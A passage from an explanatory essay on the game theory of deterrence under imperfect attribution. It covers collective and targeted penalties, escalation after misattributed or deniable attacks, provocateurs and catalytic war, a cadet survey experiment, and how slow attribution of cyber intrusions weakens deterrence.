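| What happened | No alarm | Alarm, A named | Alarm, B named | Alarm, C named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
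| All comply | 90% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| A exceeds its quota | 40% | 48% | 6% | 6% |
| B exceeds its quota | 40% | 6% | 48% | 6% |
| C exceeds its quota | 40% | 6% | 6% | 48% |

The named country pays 2.4, and the others get half each. If A exceeds its quota, it expects to pay about 1.15 and receive about 0.14, and this net payment of just over 1 is enough to deter it. If everyone complies, each country receives as much as it pays on average, so they all keep the full 2. The test still names innocent countries, but its mistakes now transfer money between countries instead of destroying it. Countries could also hand over part of their next quota instead of money. Refusing to pay ends the agreement, so a country will pay as long as future cooperation is worth more to it than 2.4.

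*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) established general conditions under which this approach works. The main one is that, for any two players, no defection by one produces the same probabilities of public signals as a defection by the other. If it holds and the players are patient enough, they can get as close as they like to full cooperation. Economists call such results folk theorems.

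To check the condition, list the probabilities of the signals for each of A's possible actions while the others comply, and do the same for B. The rank of a list is the number of rows that cannot be built from the other rows by adding and scaling. In the form given in a later *Erratum*, the condition is

rank of both lists together = rank of A's list + rank of B's list − 1.

The 1 appears because both lists include the row in which everyone complies. With the chemical test, each list has rank 2 and the combined list has rank 3, as required, but the combined list has only rank 2 with the alarm alone.

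A yes-or-no alarm can't satisfy the condition even if some defections are easier to detect than others. Suppose the alarm sounds 80% of the time when B defects and 60% of the time when A does. If B defects in five periods out of seven, the alarm sounds exactly as often as it does when A always defects. Wolitzky notes that separating two players with two options each takes at least three different signals.

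The condition doesn't require the traces to differ by much. In the example, the payment needed depends on how often the test names the right country:

| Correct after a real violation | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 6.7 |
| 40% | 16.7 |
| 33% (pure chance) | no payment works |

At 40%, a named country would have to hand over the value of more than eight periods of cooperation, quite possibly for something it did not do. Very patient players would accept that, but a government facing an election might not, so real negotiators should expect less from weak evidence than the theorem implies.

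The blog post *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005) quotes the three economists, who trace the losses in Green and Porter's model to the assumption that all firms behave alike. Even slightly unequal arrangements would avoid these losses if the firms were patient. A precise measurement of the total would help identify who defected if, for example, A could exceed its quota only by one unit, B only by two and C only by three. But this would stop working if A could also exceed its quota by two units.

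Paying the innocent parties also gives them a reason to frame somebody. In the example, B receives 1.2 whenever the test implicates A. If B can plant evidence that looks exactly like a violation by A, then planting it is a defection by B that produces the same signals as a defection by A, and the condition fails. The countries could destroy the payments instead of sharing them, but then each false alarm would again be a real loss.

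### Large groups

Collective penalties become much less effective as the number of parties grows. Suppose there are 100 parties, and each leaves a suspicious mark in 10% of periods if it complies and in 60% if it defects. If observers learn only the total number of marks, they expect about ten per period when everyone complies. A single defection hardly changes the total, so it seldom pushes the group over the threshold for punishment.

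With the same gains as before, the lowest threshold that leaves the parties any benefit from the agreement is 19 marks. Defecting raises the chance of reaching that threshold by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The penalty on every party must therefore be about 400 times the gain from defecting, and penalties from false alarms take away 1.85 of the 2 that each party gets from cooperation.

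If observers could see who left each mark, a payment of 2 from each marked party to the others would be enough, and nothing would be lost. Even if they could examine only five randomly chosen parties per period, a payment of 40 would do.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, prove general versions of these results for groups where each member's behaviour includes some independent noise. If all members' rewards rise and fall together, cooperation requires patience that grows exponentially with the size of the group. They measure patience by 1 ÷ (1 − δ), roughly the number of future periods a player cares about. They regard this as ruling out cooperation based on collective penalties in reasonably large groups.

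Targeted penalties need far less patience, but they still need information. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure it by C, the largest amount of information the signal can carry about what the members did. Cooperation is impossible when

(1 − δ) × number of members ÷ C

is large. If the group sees only an aggregate such as a market price or the total catch, C doesn't grow with the group, so Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that patience has to grow at least in proportion to its size. If a separate signal covers each member, as in the ratings on eBay, C grows along with the group. They also prove that random audits make nearly the best possible use of limited information.

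Their example of a large cartel that works is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which has more than 7,000 members and accounts for over 90% of Canadian production. It monitors each member's sales and can search rule-breakers' premises, seize their syrup and fine them. It does not seem to rely on the threat of a price war.

But targeting may not be enough if some members would never cooperate. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that such members can make voluntary contributions to a public good impossible in a large population, even if the group can pay members who contribute.

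### Evidence from experiments and real groups

Few experiments have tested these ideas with more than two players. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a 2013 experiment by Camera, Casari and Bigoni, which included a version with public monitoring and found that larger groups cooperated less. This fits the theory, but they may have done so for other reasons, such as doubts about whether strangers would do their part.

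Field studies provide some support for targeted penalties. Sugaya and Wolitzky point to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of farmers, fishers and herders, who typically watched individual members closely and punished only rule-breakers. Fear that all cooperation would collapse does not seem to have motivated them. But groups that relied on collective penalties and fell apart may be harder to find and study, so these successes don't show how often collective penalties fail.

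Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest testing their prediction that targeted penalties work much better than collective ones in large groups, even when information is scarce. An experiment could give some groups a noisy total and others a few random audits, and vary the number of players. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

### Choosing what to monitor

When parties can only punish everyone, how well they can sustain cooperation depends on whether monitoring reveals defections or confirms compliance. Wolitzky compares the two for partners who can react at very short intervals. Suppose alarms come once a year on average if both cooperate and six times a year if one defects. The partners can then get an average payoff of up to 1.8 out of 2. If the signals are instead occasional confirmations that both are cooperating, collective punishment can't sustain any cooperation, because the only sign of a defection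 is the absence of a confirmation, and almost every short interval passes without one even when both cooperate.

For the three countries with the quota, cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 5% would reduce each country's average loss from 0.2 to 0.09. Raising the detection rate from 60% to 80% would reduce it only to 0.14. The chemical test eliminates the loss without detecting any more violations. A monitoring system for several parties therefore has to tell the suspects apart as well as detect violations, unless false alarms are so rare that collective penalties cause almost no loss.

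## Escalation after deniable or misattributed attacks

In most of the deterrence models described so far, a suspect that the defender punishes by mistake does not retaliate. A real government may retaliate, because it knows it is innocent and may see the punishment as an unprovoked attack. One wrong attribution can then start a conflict between two countries that had no quarrel.

The risk of retaliation should make a defender more careful. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, a defender that would otherwise punish at 60% certainty needs 80% certainty if an innocent suspect would strike back and double the harm from the mistake. A guilty suspect might also strike back, which would raise the required certainty further or rule out punishment altogether.

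### How an innocent country reads a punishment

Punishing a country for something it did not do damages its trust most when it believes such mistakes are rare. Suppose a country thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival government is hostile and looking for a pretext to attack. It believes a hostile government would strike in 50% of crises, and a well-meaning one would strike by mistake in 5%. If the rival wrongly punishes it, the country should raise its estimate of the chance that the rival is hostile to 53%. If it believed well-meaning governments made such mistakes in 20% of crises, the estimate would rise only to 22%.

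In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) base a theory of long conflicts on a similar inference. Two groups take turns acting peacefully or aggressively. Each sees only the other's latest move and sometimes mistakes a peaceful move for an aggressive one. The effect is the same if a third party attacks and the victim blames the other group. A normal group wants to be peaceful if the other side is peaceful and to fight if the other side fights, but either group may be of a hostile type that always fights.

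After a single misreading, a normal group fights. The other group sees real aggression, cannot tell that it is a reply, and fights back. Soon neither side knows who began. A group that sees aggression on move t estimates the chance that the other group is hostile as

h ÷ [h + (1 − h) × (1 − (1 − e)ᵗ)],

where h is the chance it assumed at the start, e is the chance of misreading a peaceful move, and t counts the moves since the last fresh start. The final factor is the chance that somebody has misread at least one move by then, which is enough to set two normal groups fighting.

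Suppose h is 20% and e is 5%. Aggression on the first move implies an 83% chance that the other group is hostile. That chance falls to 64% by the third move and 49% by the sixth, because there have been more opportunities for an accident. A normal group that will risk a peaceful move once the chance drops below 50% does so on the sixth move, whether the fighting began on the second move or the fifth. If the other group is normal too, peace returns until the next misreading.

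Clearer perception reduces conflict only slightly. If the groups misread only 1% of peaceful moves, accidental conflicts are rarer, but apparent aggression is also stronger evidence of hostility, so a group doesn't try peace until the 29th move. Two normal groups then spend about 14% of their time in conflict, compared with 16% when they misread 5% of peaceful moves. Tit-for-tat players who misread each other have a similar problem. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the loss from conflict doesn't vanish even as misreadings become extremely rare, unless the initial fear of a hostile opponent vanishes as well.

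One of their examples is Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought a series of civil wars from 1851 onwards. After the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948, mobs took to the streets of Bogotá. Conservatives saw the mobs as a Liberal move against them, and all-out civil war followed. A power-sharing agreement, negotiated by some of the most hard-line leaders, brought durable peace in 1957. The start of that war fits the model better than its end. Peace may have come because power-sharing changed what each party stood to lose from the other's rule, rather than because the fighting had stopped being informative.

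The cycles also depend on what the groups want, because the fighting would never stop if a normal group preferred to attack even a peaceful neighbour, as in the prisoner's dilemma. And the groups must have forgotten how the conflict began, or at least disagree about it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that a group which learned it had started the fighting would realise that the other side's aggression was only a reply, and would return to peace.

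### Provocateurs

Sometimes a third party wants two countries to fight. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2012) study two countries, A and B, whose leaders each choose a hawkish or a peaceful policy. Each leader privately knows how costly a hawkish policy would be for them. A provocateur in country A, who knows the cost to A's leader, wants A to be hawkish and B to be peaceful. The provocateur can only make a public gesture.

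Suppose a leader gains 20 from being hawkish towards a peaceful neighbour and loses 60 from being peaceful towards a hawkish one. The cost of a hawkish policy lies anywhere between 0 and 100 with equal likelihood. A leader then chooses the hawkish policy when

cost < 20 + 40 × chance that the other leader is hawkish.

Without a provocateur, each leader is hawkish if their own cost of being hawkish is below about 33. Both are peaceful 44% of the time, and both are hawkish 11% of the time. The provocateur makes the gesture only when A's cost is between about 34 and 44. In that range, A's leader would rather have peace but will turn hawkish out of fear. B's leader understands this, expects a hawkish A, and becomes hawkish 60% of the time, as A feared. With the provocateur, both leaders are hawkish 18% of the time and both are peaceful only 36% of the time.

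Even when no provocation occurs, B becomes slightly more hawkish, because it infers that A's leader isn't one of the nervous ones who would otherwise have chosen peace. Every type of leader in both countries would be better off if the provocateur did not exist.

In this model, everybody knows who the provocateur is and what the provocateur wants, so correct attribution does not prevent the conflict. The two leaders could in principle agree to ignore the provocation, but even a leader who plans to escalate wants the other to stand down, so an appeal for calm is not evidence of peaceful intentions. A leader who fails to react may also look weak at home, and if that is damaging enough, there is no peaceful agreement that both leaders would keep.

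Baliga and Sjöström apply this to India and Pakistan. In late 2001 Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had sent troops to the Afghan border and was trying to suppress militant groups. That December, militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised for war, and Musharraf moved the troops to the Indian border, which took pressure off the militants. A provocateur can cause this kind of escalation only if each side's hawkishness makes the other more hawkish. If leaders instead tend to back down when they expect a fight, a provocateur has no influence.

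### Catalytic war

A hidden provocateur could be more dangerous, since each side may blame the other. Cold War strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war, after the chemical catalyst that starts a reaction but is unchanged by it (Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*). The idea had entered the academic literature by 1962, with Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war*, though no such war has ever happened.

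In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson (2021) writes that many people considered it unworkable for a third party to provoke a nuclear war between two others. Johnson thinks this is becoming more plausible, because the third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon to start a nuclear crisis. It could interfere with early-warning systems, forge a video of generals planning a strike, or attack two rivals at once so that each blames the other. Leaders in a crisis already expect the worst of each other and have little time, so they may not check.

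These scenarios are fictional, and they leave out a difficulty that a would-be catalyst faces. Two rivals attacked at the same moment have some reason to suspect a third party. The catalyst also has to deceive two intelligence services, and if either uncovers the trick, both countries have a common enemy.

### Could misattribution stop a conflict from spreading?

Uncertainty about the culprit can also limit escalation. Baliga and colleagues conjecture that a wrongly punished country may do nothing if it can't tell who struck it. Misattribution would then act as a "firewall" against global escalation.

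Uncertainty about the culprit could prevent many retaliatory strikes. If every country that suffers a strike hits somebody in return 90% of the time, one mistaken strike leads to nine more on average. If uncertainty lowers the rate to 50%, it leads to only one more. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find a similar effect between two groups, whose leaders tend to fight when they are confident that the other side started a conflict and tend to be peaceful when they are unsure.

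Uncertainty can stop a wrongly punished country from retaliating only if the punishment is anonymous, but a defender that punishes to deter usually wants people to know who did it and why. A government that has publicly accused a country of an attack would struggle to hide its role if that country's power grid failed a week later. The conjecture that uncertainty limits escalation is more convincing for covert retaliation. Even then, the wrongly punished country may strike another country that it suspects, which would redirect the conflict rather than end it.

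### Misattributions that did not start a war

In 1998, teenagers exploited weaknesses in an operating system to break into US military networks and take sensitive data. Investigators in the case, known as Solar Sunrise, first blamed Iraq. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and the United States was then preparing for possible military action in Iraq in support of UN weapons inspections.

The timing made this mistake easy. Suppose traffic from the Gulf appears in half of all Iraqi intrusions and in a tenth of everybody else's. If Iraq is normally behind 5% of intrusions, there is a 21% chance that Iraq is behind an intrusion with such traffic. If investigators expect Iraq to be behind 40% because of the crisis, they would put the chance at 77%. Such expectations may be reasonable, but they mean that investigators are most likely to blame a rival for an outsider's attack when both sides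 are ready to fight. If the United States had punished Iraq for the intrusions, Iraq would have found it hard to believe that the mistake was honest.

The opposite error occurred after the 2016 hacking of the Democratic National Committee, which Baliga and colleagues say was first attributed to a lone Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0. American authorities later concluded that Russian security agencies had invented this persona to hide their involvement. Blaming an individual for a state's attack carries less risk of war than blaming a state for the work of teenagers, but nobody tries to punish the state until the error is corrected.

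In 2016, a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry confirmed that the story was invented. The Modern War Institute uses the episode to show how a false report can draw a nuclear threat from a minister.

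As with false flags, the known cases are a poor guide to how common the problem is, because a government that had attacked the wrong country would have strong reasons not to look for its mistake.

### Deniable is not the same as uncertain

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, stress the difference between uncertainty and deniability. A defender is uncertain when it doubts who attacked it. An attack is deniable when the attacker has arranged to be able to refuse responsibility, even if everybody knows who did it. For example, there was hardly any doubt about where the "little green men", soldiers without insignia who appeared in Ukraine, had come from. After the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities, Iran denied involvement despite video evidence, while the Iran-aligned Houthi movement claimed responsibility.

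Uncertainty about who attacked makes a defender more likely to punish the wrong country. Deniability can affect retaliation even when the defender is sure who attacked, because allies and the public may believe the denial or find a harsh response unjust. The defender may also welcome an excuse to avoid a larger war. Experiments on deniable attacks can therefore help estimate how strongly governments might respond, but are of little use in estimating how often they would retaliate against the wrong country.

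### An experiment with military cadets

Sukin and Hedgecock asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy to imagine an attack on American forces in Somalia, with casualties of four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. They randomly varied whether it was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and whether the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. The cadets then chose one response from a list that included armed and cyber operations against the state or the insurgents, sanctions, a denunciation and doing nothing.

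A response counted as escalation if it moved from cyber to armed force, or from the insurgents to the state behind them. By this measure, 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5.0% after an armed attack. The rate was 27.5% after attacks by insurgents and 13.5% after attacks by the Iranian army.

These differences exaggerate the effect of deniability. An armed attack by the Iranian army is already at the top of both scales, so no response to it could count as escalation. The fairest comparison is between the two kinds of attack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, because cadets could escalate in response to either. Sukin and Hedgecock also calculated what would happen if cadets picked responses at random.

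| Attack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents | De-escalate | Respond in kind | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, cadets' choices | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| Cyberattack, random choices | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Armed attack, cadets' choices | 43% | 48% | 9% |
| Armed attack, random choices | 57% | 14% | 29% |

Cadets escalated more often than chance would predict after the cyberattack and much less often after the armed attack, so the list of options explains only part of the gap between 54% and 9%.

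Cadets favored milder retaliation after deniable attacks. When the Iranian army carried out the attack, 27% wanted an armed attack on Iran. When the attackers were insurgents with known ties to Iran, only 7% did, although 71% of the cadets given that scenario thought the ties were strong. With the cadets' backgrounds and views held constant, support for an armed strike on a state was about 8 percentage points lower after a cyberattack than after an armed attack. It was 21 points lower when the attacker was a sponsored group rather than the Iranian army, and 24 points lower when the group had no named sponsor.

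The two findings are compatible because escalation after a deniable attack starts from a lower level. Hitting insurgents with armed force after a cyberattack counts as escalation, but it is still much milder than bombing Iran. The word "escalation" may also be misleading here. The imagined cyberattack caused as many casualties as the armed one, so a cadet who answered it with armed force might have considered the response proportionate. Cyberattacks made cadets only about 6 percentage points more likely to want any military response, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

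In their written explanations, cadets mostly focused on deterring further attacks without starting a larger war. Few worried about what others would think, though one wrote of Iran's backing of the insurgents that "we cannot necessarily prove this."

### Other experiments and what they leave out

Sukin and Hedgecock summarise several earlier studies on parts of the same question. Scott Williamson's 2023 experiments, run on three surveys, found that people wanted forceful retaliation against proxies at least as much as against the states that sponsor them, but blamed the sponsor less when it used a proxy. This suggests that using a proxy protects the sponsor without reducing the public's demand for retaliation. In the same year, Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave reported that Americans were more willing to retaliate for a cyberattack by a state or a terrorist organisation than for one by unaffiliated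 individuals. If so, how investigators first label an intruder matters a great deal, as in the cases of Solar Sunrise and Guccifer 2.0.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider argued in 2019 that a firebreak separates cyber from conventional conflict, so responses to a cyberattack tend to stay in cyberspace. The cadets' choices only partly fit this argument. About a third chose armed force after a cyberattack, while 12% chose a cyber operation after an armed attack.

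In 2023, Hedgecock and Sukin studied how confidence in an attribution affects public support for retaliation. That study and the survey described earlier, in which Americans wanted about 60% certainty before retaliating, are closer to the problem of an unknown culprit than Hedgecock and Sukin's work on deniability.

Surveys are good at isolating causes. The cadets' scenarios differed only in the attacker and the means, whereas real crises differ in many ways at once. But each cadet answered once, alone, and faced no retaliation. Cadets are also more hawkish than civilians, and junior officers do not decide whether to bomb Iran, although they may help choose smaller responses. Officers in a wargame at the US Naval War College were cautious with cyber operations because they feared retaliation. Abramson and Baram, who studied real cyberattacks in the Gulf, found that states looked for face-saving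 ways to de-escalate even when confident who had attacked them.

None of these experiments put respondents in the position of a country punished for an attack it did not commit, yet escalation can spiral only if that country reacts. A researcher could tell some respondents that their country had been wrongly punished in this way, and vary how honest the mistake seemed, whether the attacker was known and how much of the damage it could undo.

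### Slowing a spiral

A hotline lets two governments talk before either acts on a wrong attribution. A 2004 model by Baliga and Sjöström gives some support to the idea that talking helps. In it, leaders who fear each other can reduce the risk of conflict by exchanging messages, because the messages separate some of the tougher leaders from the rest, and the moderate ones can then trust each other. But a message only helps if not everybody would send it. Israel's denial in 2016 was believable because a government that wants to threaten someone has no reason to deny the threat. A country accused of a secret attack will deny it whether or not it is guilty, so a hotline is more useful if governments also use it to share evidence.

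Reversible responses, such as freezing assets or blocking traffic, do less harm if they target an innocent country, and they also give that country less reason to think its rival is hostile. In the example above, an innocent country that suffered a strike thought it 53% likely that its rival was hostile. Suppose a hostile government would settle for a freeze in only 10% of crises, while a well-meaning one would still impose one by mistake in 5%. After a freeze, the innocent country would think it only 18% likely that its rival was hostile. But as with any mild weapon, having the option can weaken deterrence.

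Waiting gives investigators time to correct themselves, as they did in 1998. It helps most when new evidence is likely to arrive soon and a strike would be irreversible. However, late punishment deters less. Governments can make waiting easier by deciding before a crisis how long they will investigate, so that a pause does not look like weakness.

Joint investigation addresses the uncertainty that causes cycles of conflict in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, where neither side knows how the fighting began. If both sides accept a finding that it began with an accident or a third party, they have no reason to keep fighting. The investigation could also prolong the conflict by showing that one side attacked on purpose. That side would therefore prefer to obstruct it, but refusing to cooperate is weak evidence of guilt, because innocent governments also have networks and sources they don't want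 a rival to see.

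## When attribution comes too late

A defender that waits for better evidence is less likely to punish an innocent country, but waiting weakens its threat. It takes time to notice a violation, more time to name the culprit with enough confidence to act, and still more for the punishment to take effect. The first two periods make up the attribution delay.

*Inside the Fourth EU Cyber Sanctions Package* (Soesanto, 2025) describes a case with all three delays. Intruders broke into the servers of three Estonian ministries in November 2020. Estonia took weeks to notice the breach, which it disclosed on 1 December. It took almost four years to name the culprits, three officers of Russia's GRU, on 5 September 2024. The European Union imposed sanctions on them nearly five months later, on 27 January 2025.

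### Two ways delay weakens a threat

Delay matters partly because violators discount the future. If a violator discounts at 10% a year, a penalty of 100 that arrives after four years counts for only 68 today. For a leader who has a 25% chance of losing office each year and doesn't care what happens afterwards, it counts for 32. The defender can offset the delay by raising the penalty to 146 in the first case and 316 in the second.

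The other reason is that the violation may destroy the means of punishing it. A state could use the delay to disable the forces that would have retaliated, or to finish a forbidden weapon or a fast AI project that makes retaliation too dangerous. It would then have a decisive advantage, a lead so large that nobody could effectively punish it.

### A race against the violator

Suppose that attribution takes six months on average and that a violator becomes unpunishable after three. Suppose also that an investigation is as likely to succeed on any one day as on any other, for as long as it lasts. The delay then follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution, and

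chance that attribution arrives in time = 1 − e^(−months until unpunishable ÷ average delay in months) = 1 − e^(−3/6) ≈ 39%,

where e is about 2.718. The basic condition for deterrence becomes

gain < penalty × (chance of punishment if guilty × chance that attribution arrives in time − chance of punishment if innocent).

Here the chance of punishment if guilty assumes that the defender is still able to punish. The new factor applies only to the guilty, because the defender can still punish an innocent actor by mistake after a year. The defender from the first section punishes the guilty 90% of the time and the innocent 10% of the time. With a penalty of 100, it used to deter every violation worth less than 80. With the new factor, it deters only those worth less than about 25.

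| Average time to attribution | Arrives within three months | Gains that a penalty of 100 deters | Penalty needed to deter a gain of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95% | below 76 | 106 |
| 3 months | 63% | below 47 | 171 |
| 6 months | 39% | below 25 | 315 |
| 12 months | 22% | below 10 | 807 |
| 24 months | 12% | below 1 | about 13,900 |

Raising the penalty, as the last column might suggest, adds deterrence only through the cases in which attribution arrives in time. When attribution takes six months on average, it comes too late in 61% of cases, and the violator then loses nothing whether the penalty is 100 or 10,000, because nobody can impose it. Penalties are also limited, since a state cannot lose more than it has. If the defender could take away at most 200, it could not deter a violation worth more than 51, and a decisive advantage may well be worth more.

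A harsher penalty also gives the violator a stronger reason to hurry. If the violator could become unpunishable in two months instead of three, the chance of timely attribution would fall from 39% to 28%. That would cut the expected punishment by about 10 if the penalty is 100, and by about 31 if the penalty is 315.

The average delay is a poor guide to how often attribution arrives in time. Suppose it must arrive within three months. If attribution always took exactly six months, it would always be too late. If noticing the attack and naming the culprit each took three months on average, with independent exponential distributions, the total would still average six months, but attribution would arrive in time in 26% of cases. That share is low because a slow first step leaves little time for the second.

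### When slower information helps

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) found in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that faster information can harm cooperation. They compared the effects of lowering the interest rate (which makes the partners more patient), shortening the periods between decisions, and speeding up reporting. The three changes are equivalent if partners observe each other perfectly. If monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate still helps, but once the rate is low, shorter periods and faster reporting make cooperation harder.

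For example, the three countries with a quota share an alarm that goes off in 10% of periods when everyone complies and in 60% when one country cheats to gain 1. Suspending cooperation after every alarm deters cheating, but each country then loses an average of 0.2 per period to false alarms.

Now suppose a monitoring agency keeps its results secret and publishes them two periods at a time. The countries suspend cooperation only if the alarm went off in both periods. This happens 1% of the time if everyone complies and 6% if one country cheats once. Because the difference is only five percentage points, each country has to lose 20 from a suspension to deter cheating. But mistaken suspensions are so rare that the average loss falls to 0.2 per two periods, half as much as before. Publishing three periods at a time would cut the loss to a third of its original level but require a penalty of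 200.

The secrecy is essential. If the countries learned that the first period had passed without an alarm, they would know that no suspension could follow, and they could all cheat in the second. As long as they don't know, the same possible suspension deters them in both periods.

Slower reporting works only if the countries are patient and would lose a lot if cooperation stopped, since the rare penalty has to be large. It also requires that nobody see the results early. And it is useful only where penalties fall on everyone, because if a test could identify the likely culprit, payments between the countries would already have removed the loss from false alarms.

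Finally, the agreement has to survive between reports, and it can't if a single violation can put a country beyond punishment. If a country needs three months to get there and the agency publishes every six months, the country can start just after one report and finish before the next. By the time the next report appears, the country may no longer need the cooperation that the others threaten to withdraw. So it may be reasonable to report on a fishing quota in batches, but a ban on a decisive weapon needs immediate reports.

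### How long attribution takes

The Stuxnet worm, which disrupted Iran's centrifuges for over a year, is the best-known example of a long first delay. As Baliga and colleagues recount, European security researchers, not the Iranians, eventually uncovered it. The worm was infecting computers all over the world but was set to do damage only under conditions specific to the plant at Natanz. Iran could not look for a culprit while it was blaming faulty parts, so even perfect forensics would not have helped it retaliate sooner.

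Most intrusions are discovered much faster. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in the breaches that Mandiant, Google's security company, investigated for clients in 2025. For espionage, the median was 122 days. If the espionage delays were exponentially distributed, their average would be about 176 days, so detection alone would take nearly all of the six months in the example.

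Late detection can also delay attribution. Intruders using a tool called BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their network logs after 90 days. By the time somebody noticed the intrusion, the records of how it began were gone.

The *Attribution Tracker* from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project, measures how long it takes until somebody publicly names a culprit. It shows that most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, but some take 50 months or longer. The average is falling. However, the tracker counts reports by security companies and claims by the attackers, and official accusations and criminal charges take longer. It also omits incidents that nobody has noticed or attributed, which makes attribution look faster than it is.

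Official attribution has been slow in recent cases. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) notes that Germany blamed Russian military hackers in 2025 for an August 2024 breach of its air traffic control, although the press had pointed to Russia shortly after the attack. Czechia, the EU and NATO responded in May 2025 to a Chinese operation dating from 2022 against the Czech foreign ministry.

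*Attribution* (2021), a study by the German research institute SWP, examined five operations that led to EU sanctions. The table shows two of them alongside the Estonian case, with all times counted from the start of each operation.

| Target | Authorities noticed | Official named the culprit | EU sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| German parliament, April 2015 | within about 2 months | about 1 year | 5½ years |
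| Chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague, April 2018 | during the attempt | just under 6 months | 2¼ years |
| Estonian ministries, November 2020 | within about 1 month | nearly 4 years | just over 4 years |

Technical difficulty explains only part of these delays. In The Hague, Dutch intelligence caught four Russian agents in a car park with their equipment, and the call logs on their phones linked them to GRU headquarters. The Netherlands put them on a plane home the next day but did not publicly accuse Russia for almost six months. By June 2015, a security researcher suspected the right group of the attack on the German parliament.

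SWP blames the EU's slowness partly on the rule that all member states must agree to sanctions, and partly on the need for evidence that would survive a challenge in court. In the Estonian case, by contrast, Soesanto finds that the EU acted quickly once Estonia asked. Estonian police had identified a suspect early on. The government may have waited because it was working with 13 other services in nine countries, or because it did not want to confront Russia alone. Soesanto also thinks Estonia probably coordinated its push for sanctions with former prime minister Kaja Kallas's bid to become the EU's foreign policy chief.

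Lee (2021), in *Strategic Publicity*, studied the timing of American attributions between 2010 and 2020 and found no systematic effect from domestic politics, relations with the accused state or earlier accusations by private companies. Two case studies suggested that the habits of the agency making the accusation mattered more.

These dates therefore measure when governments chose to speak publicly. A government may know the culprit, or even retaliate in secret, much earlier, but deterrence suffers if violators see only the public record. The Cipher Brief's *Romania Pays the Cyber Price for Backing Ukraine* argues that the sanctions lost much of their effect and made Europe look weak because they came three years after the NotPetya attack and five years after the attack on the German parliament. SWP doubts that travel bans and frozen accounts deter such attackers at all. The new sanctions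 added nothing for some of the Russian officers, who were already under the same restrictions for something else.

### The nuclear comparison

A nuclear explosion in a city would be detected almost immediately. Laboratories could analyse the debris and compare it with what they know of each state's materials, but the comparison would be only as reliable as their reference samples. Nobody has had to trace a bomb of unknown origin used in an attack, so there is no record of how long it takes. In the closest case, an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans in September 1979 that looked like a nuclear test, and the United States has never officially named a culprit.

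Lieber and Press's more optimistic view, that investigators would find the state behind a terrorist bomb, rests mostly on intelligence rather than laboratory work. Their argument also holds if identifying the state takes a long time. A single terrorist bomb would not destroy the American arsenal, so the United States could wait a year and still punish the state that supplied it. After the same delay, it might no longer be able to punish a state that had been secretly building its own arsenal.

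### Remedies and their errors

The most direct remedy is assured retaliation, which keeps the means of punishment out of the violator's reach. Nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines so they can retaliate even after a devastating first strike. In the example, if the violator needed a year instead of three months to become unpunishable, attribution would arrive in time in 86% of cases, and the threat would deter violations with gains of up to 68. The defender could also investigate for longer and make fewer mistakes.

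But protected forces do not help against a violator that makes itself immune by other means, such as an effective missile defence. The defender may also overestimate how safe its forces are. And a violator may doubt that anybody would start a war over something that happened a year ago.

Another option is to punish provisionally on early evidence and reverse the penalty if the suspect turns out to be innocent. Suppose early evidence takes one month on average, and a defender who relies on it punishes the guilty 60% of the time and the innocent 25% of the time. The defender would then deter attacks with gains of up to 32, compared with 25 if it waited for firm proof. If it punished the innocent 35% of the time, it would deter only attacks with gains below 22, so it would do better to wait. Early evidence can be badly wrong. According to SWP, investigators first attributed the 2015 attack on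 the French broadcaster TV5 Monde to Islamic State and only later discovered that it was a false flag.

A provisional penalty is more useful if it also slows the violator down. Cutting off supplies so that a forbidden project takes six months instead of three would raise the chance of attributing the violation in time from 39% to 63%. Freezing the violator's bank account would have no such effect, and the violator might not care about the money after winning.

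Automatic penalties shorten the last delay by removing the political decision. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participating state could formally complain of serious non-compliance. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a power friendly to Iran could not veto them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. In the EU, by contrast, a single member state can block sanctions, and SWP recommends allowing them by qualified majority. However, automatic penalties take effect even if the accusation is unsound. Like pre-delegated retaliation, they also leave little time to notice planted evidence.

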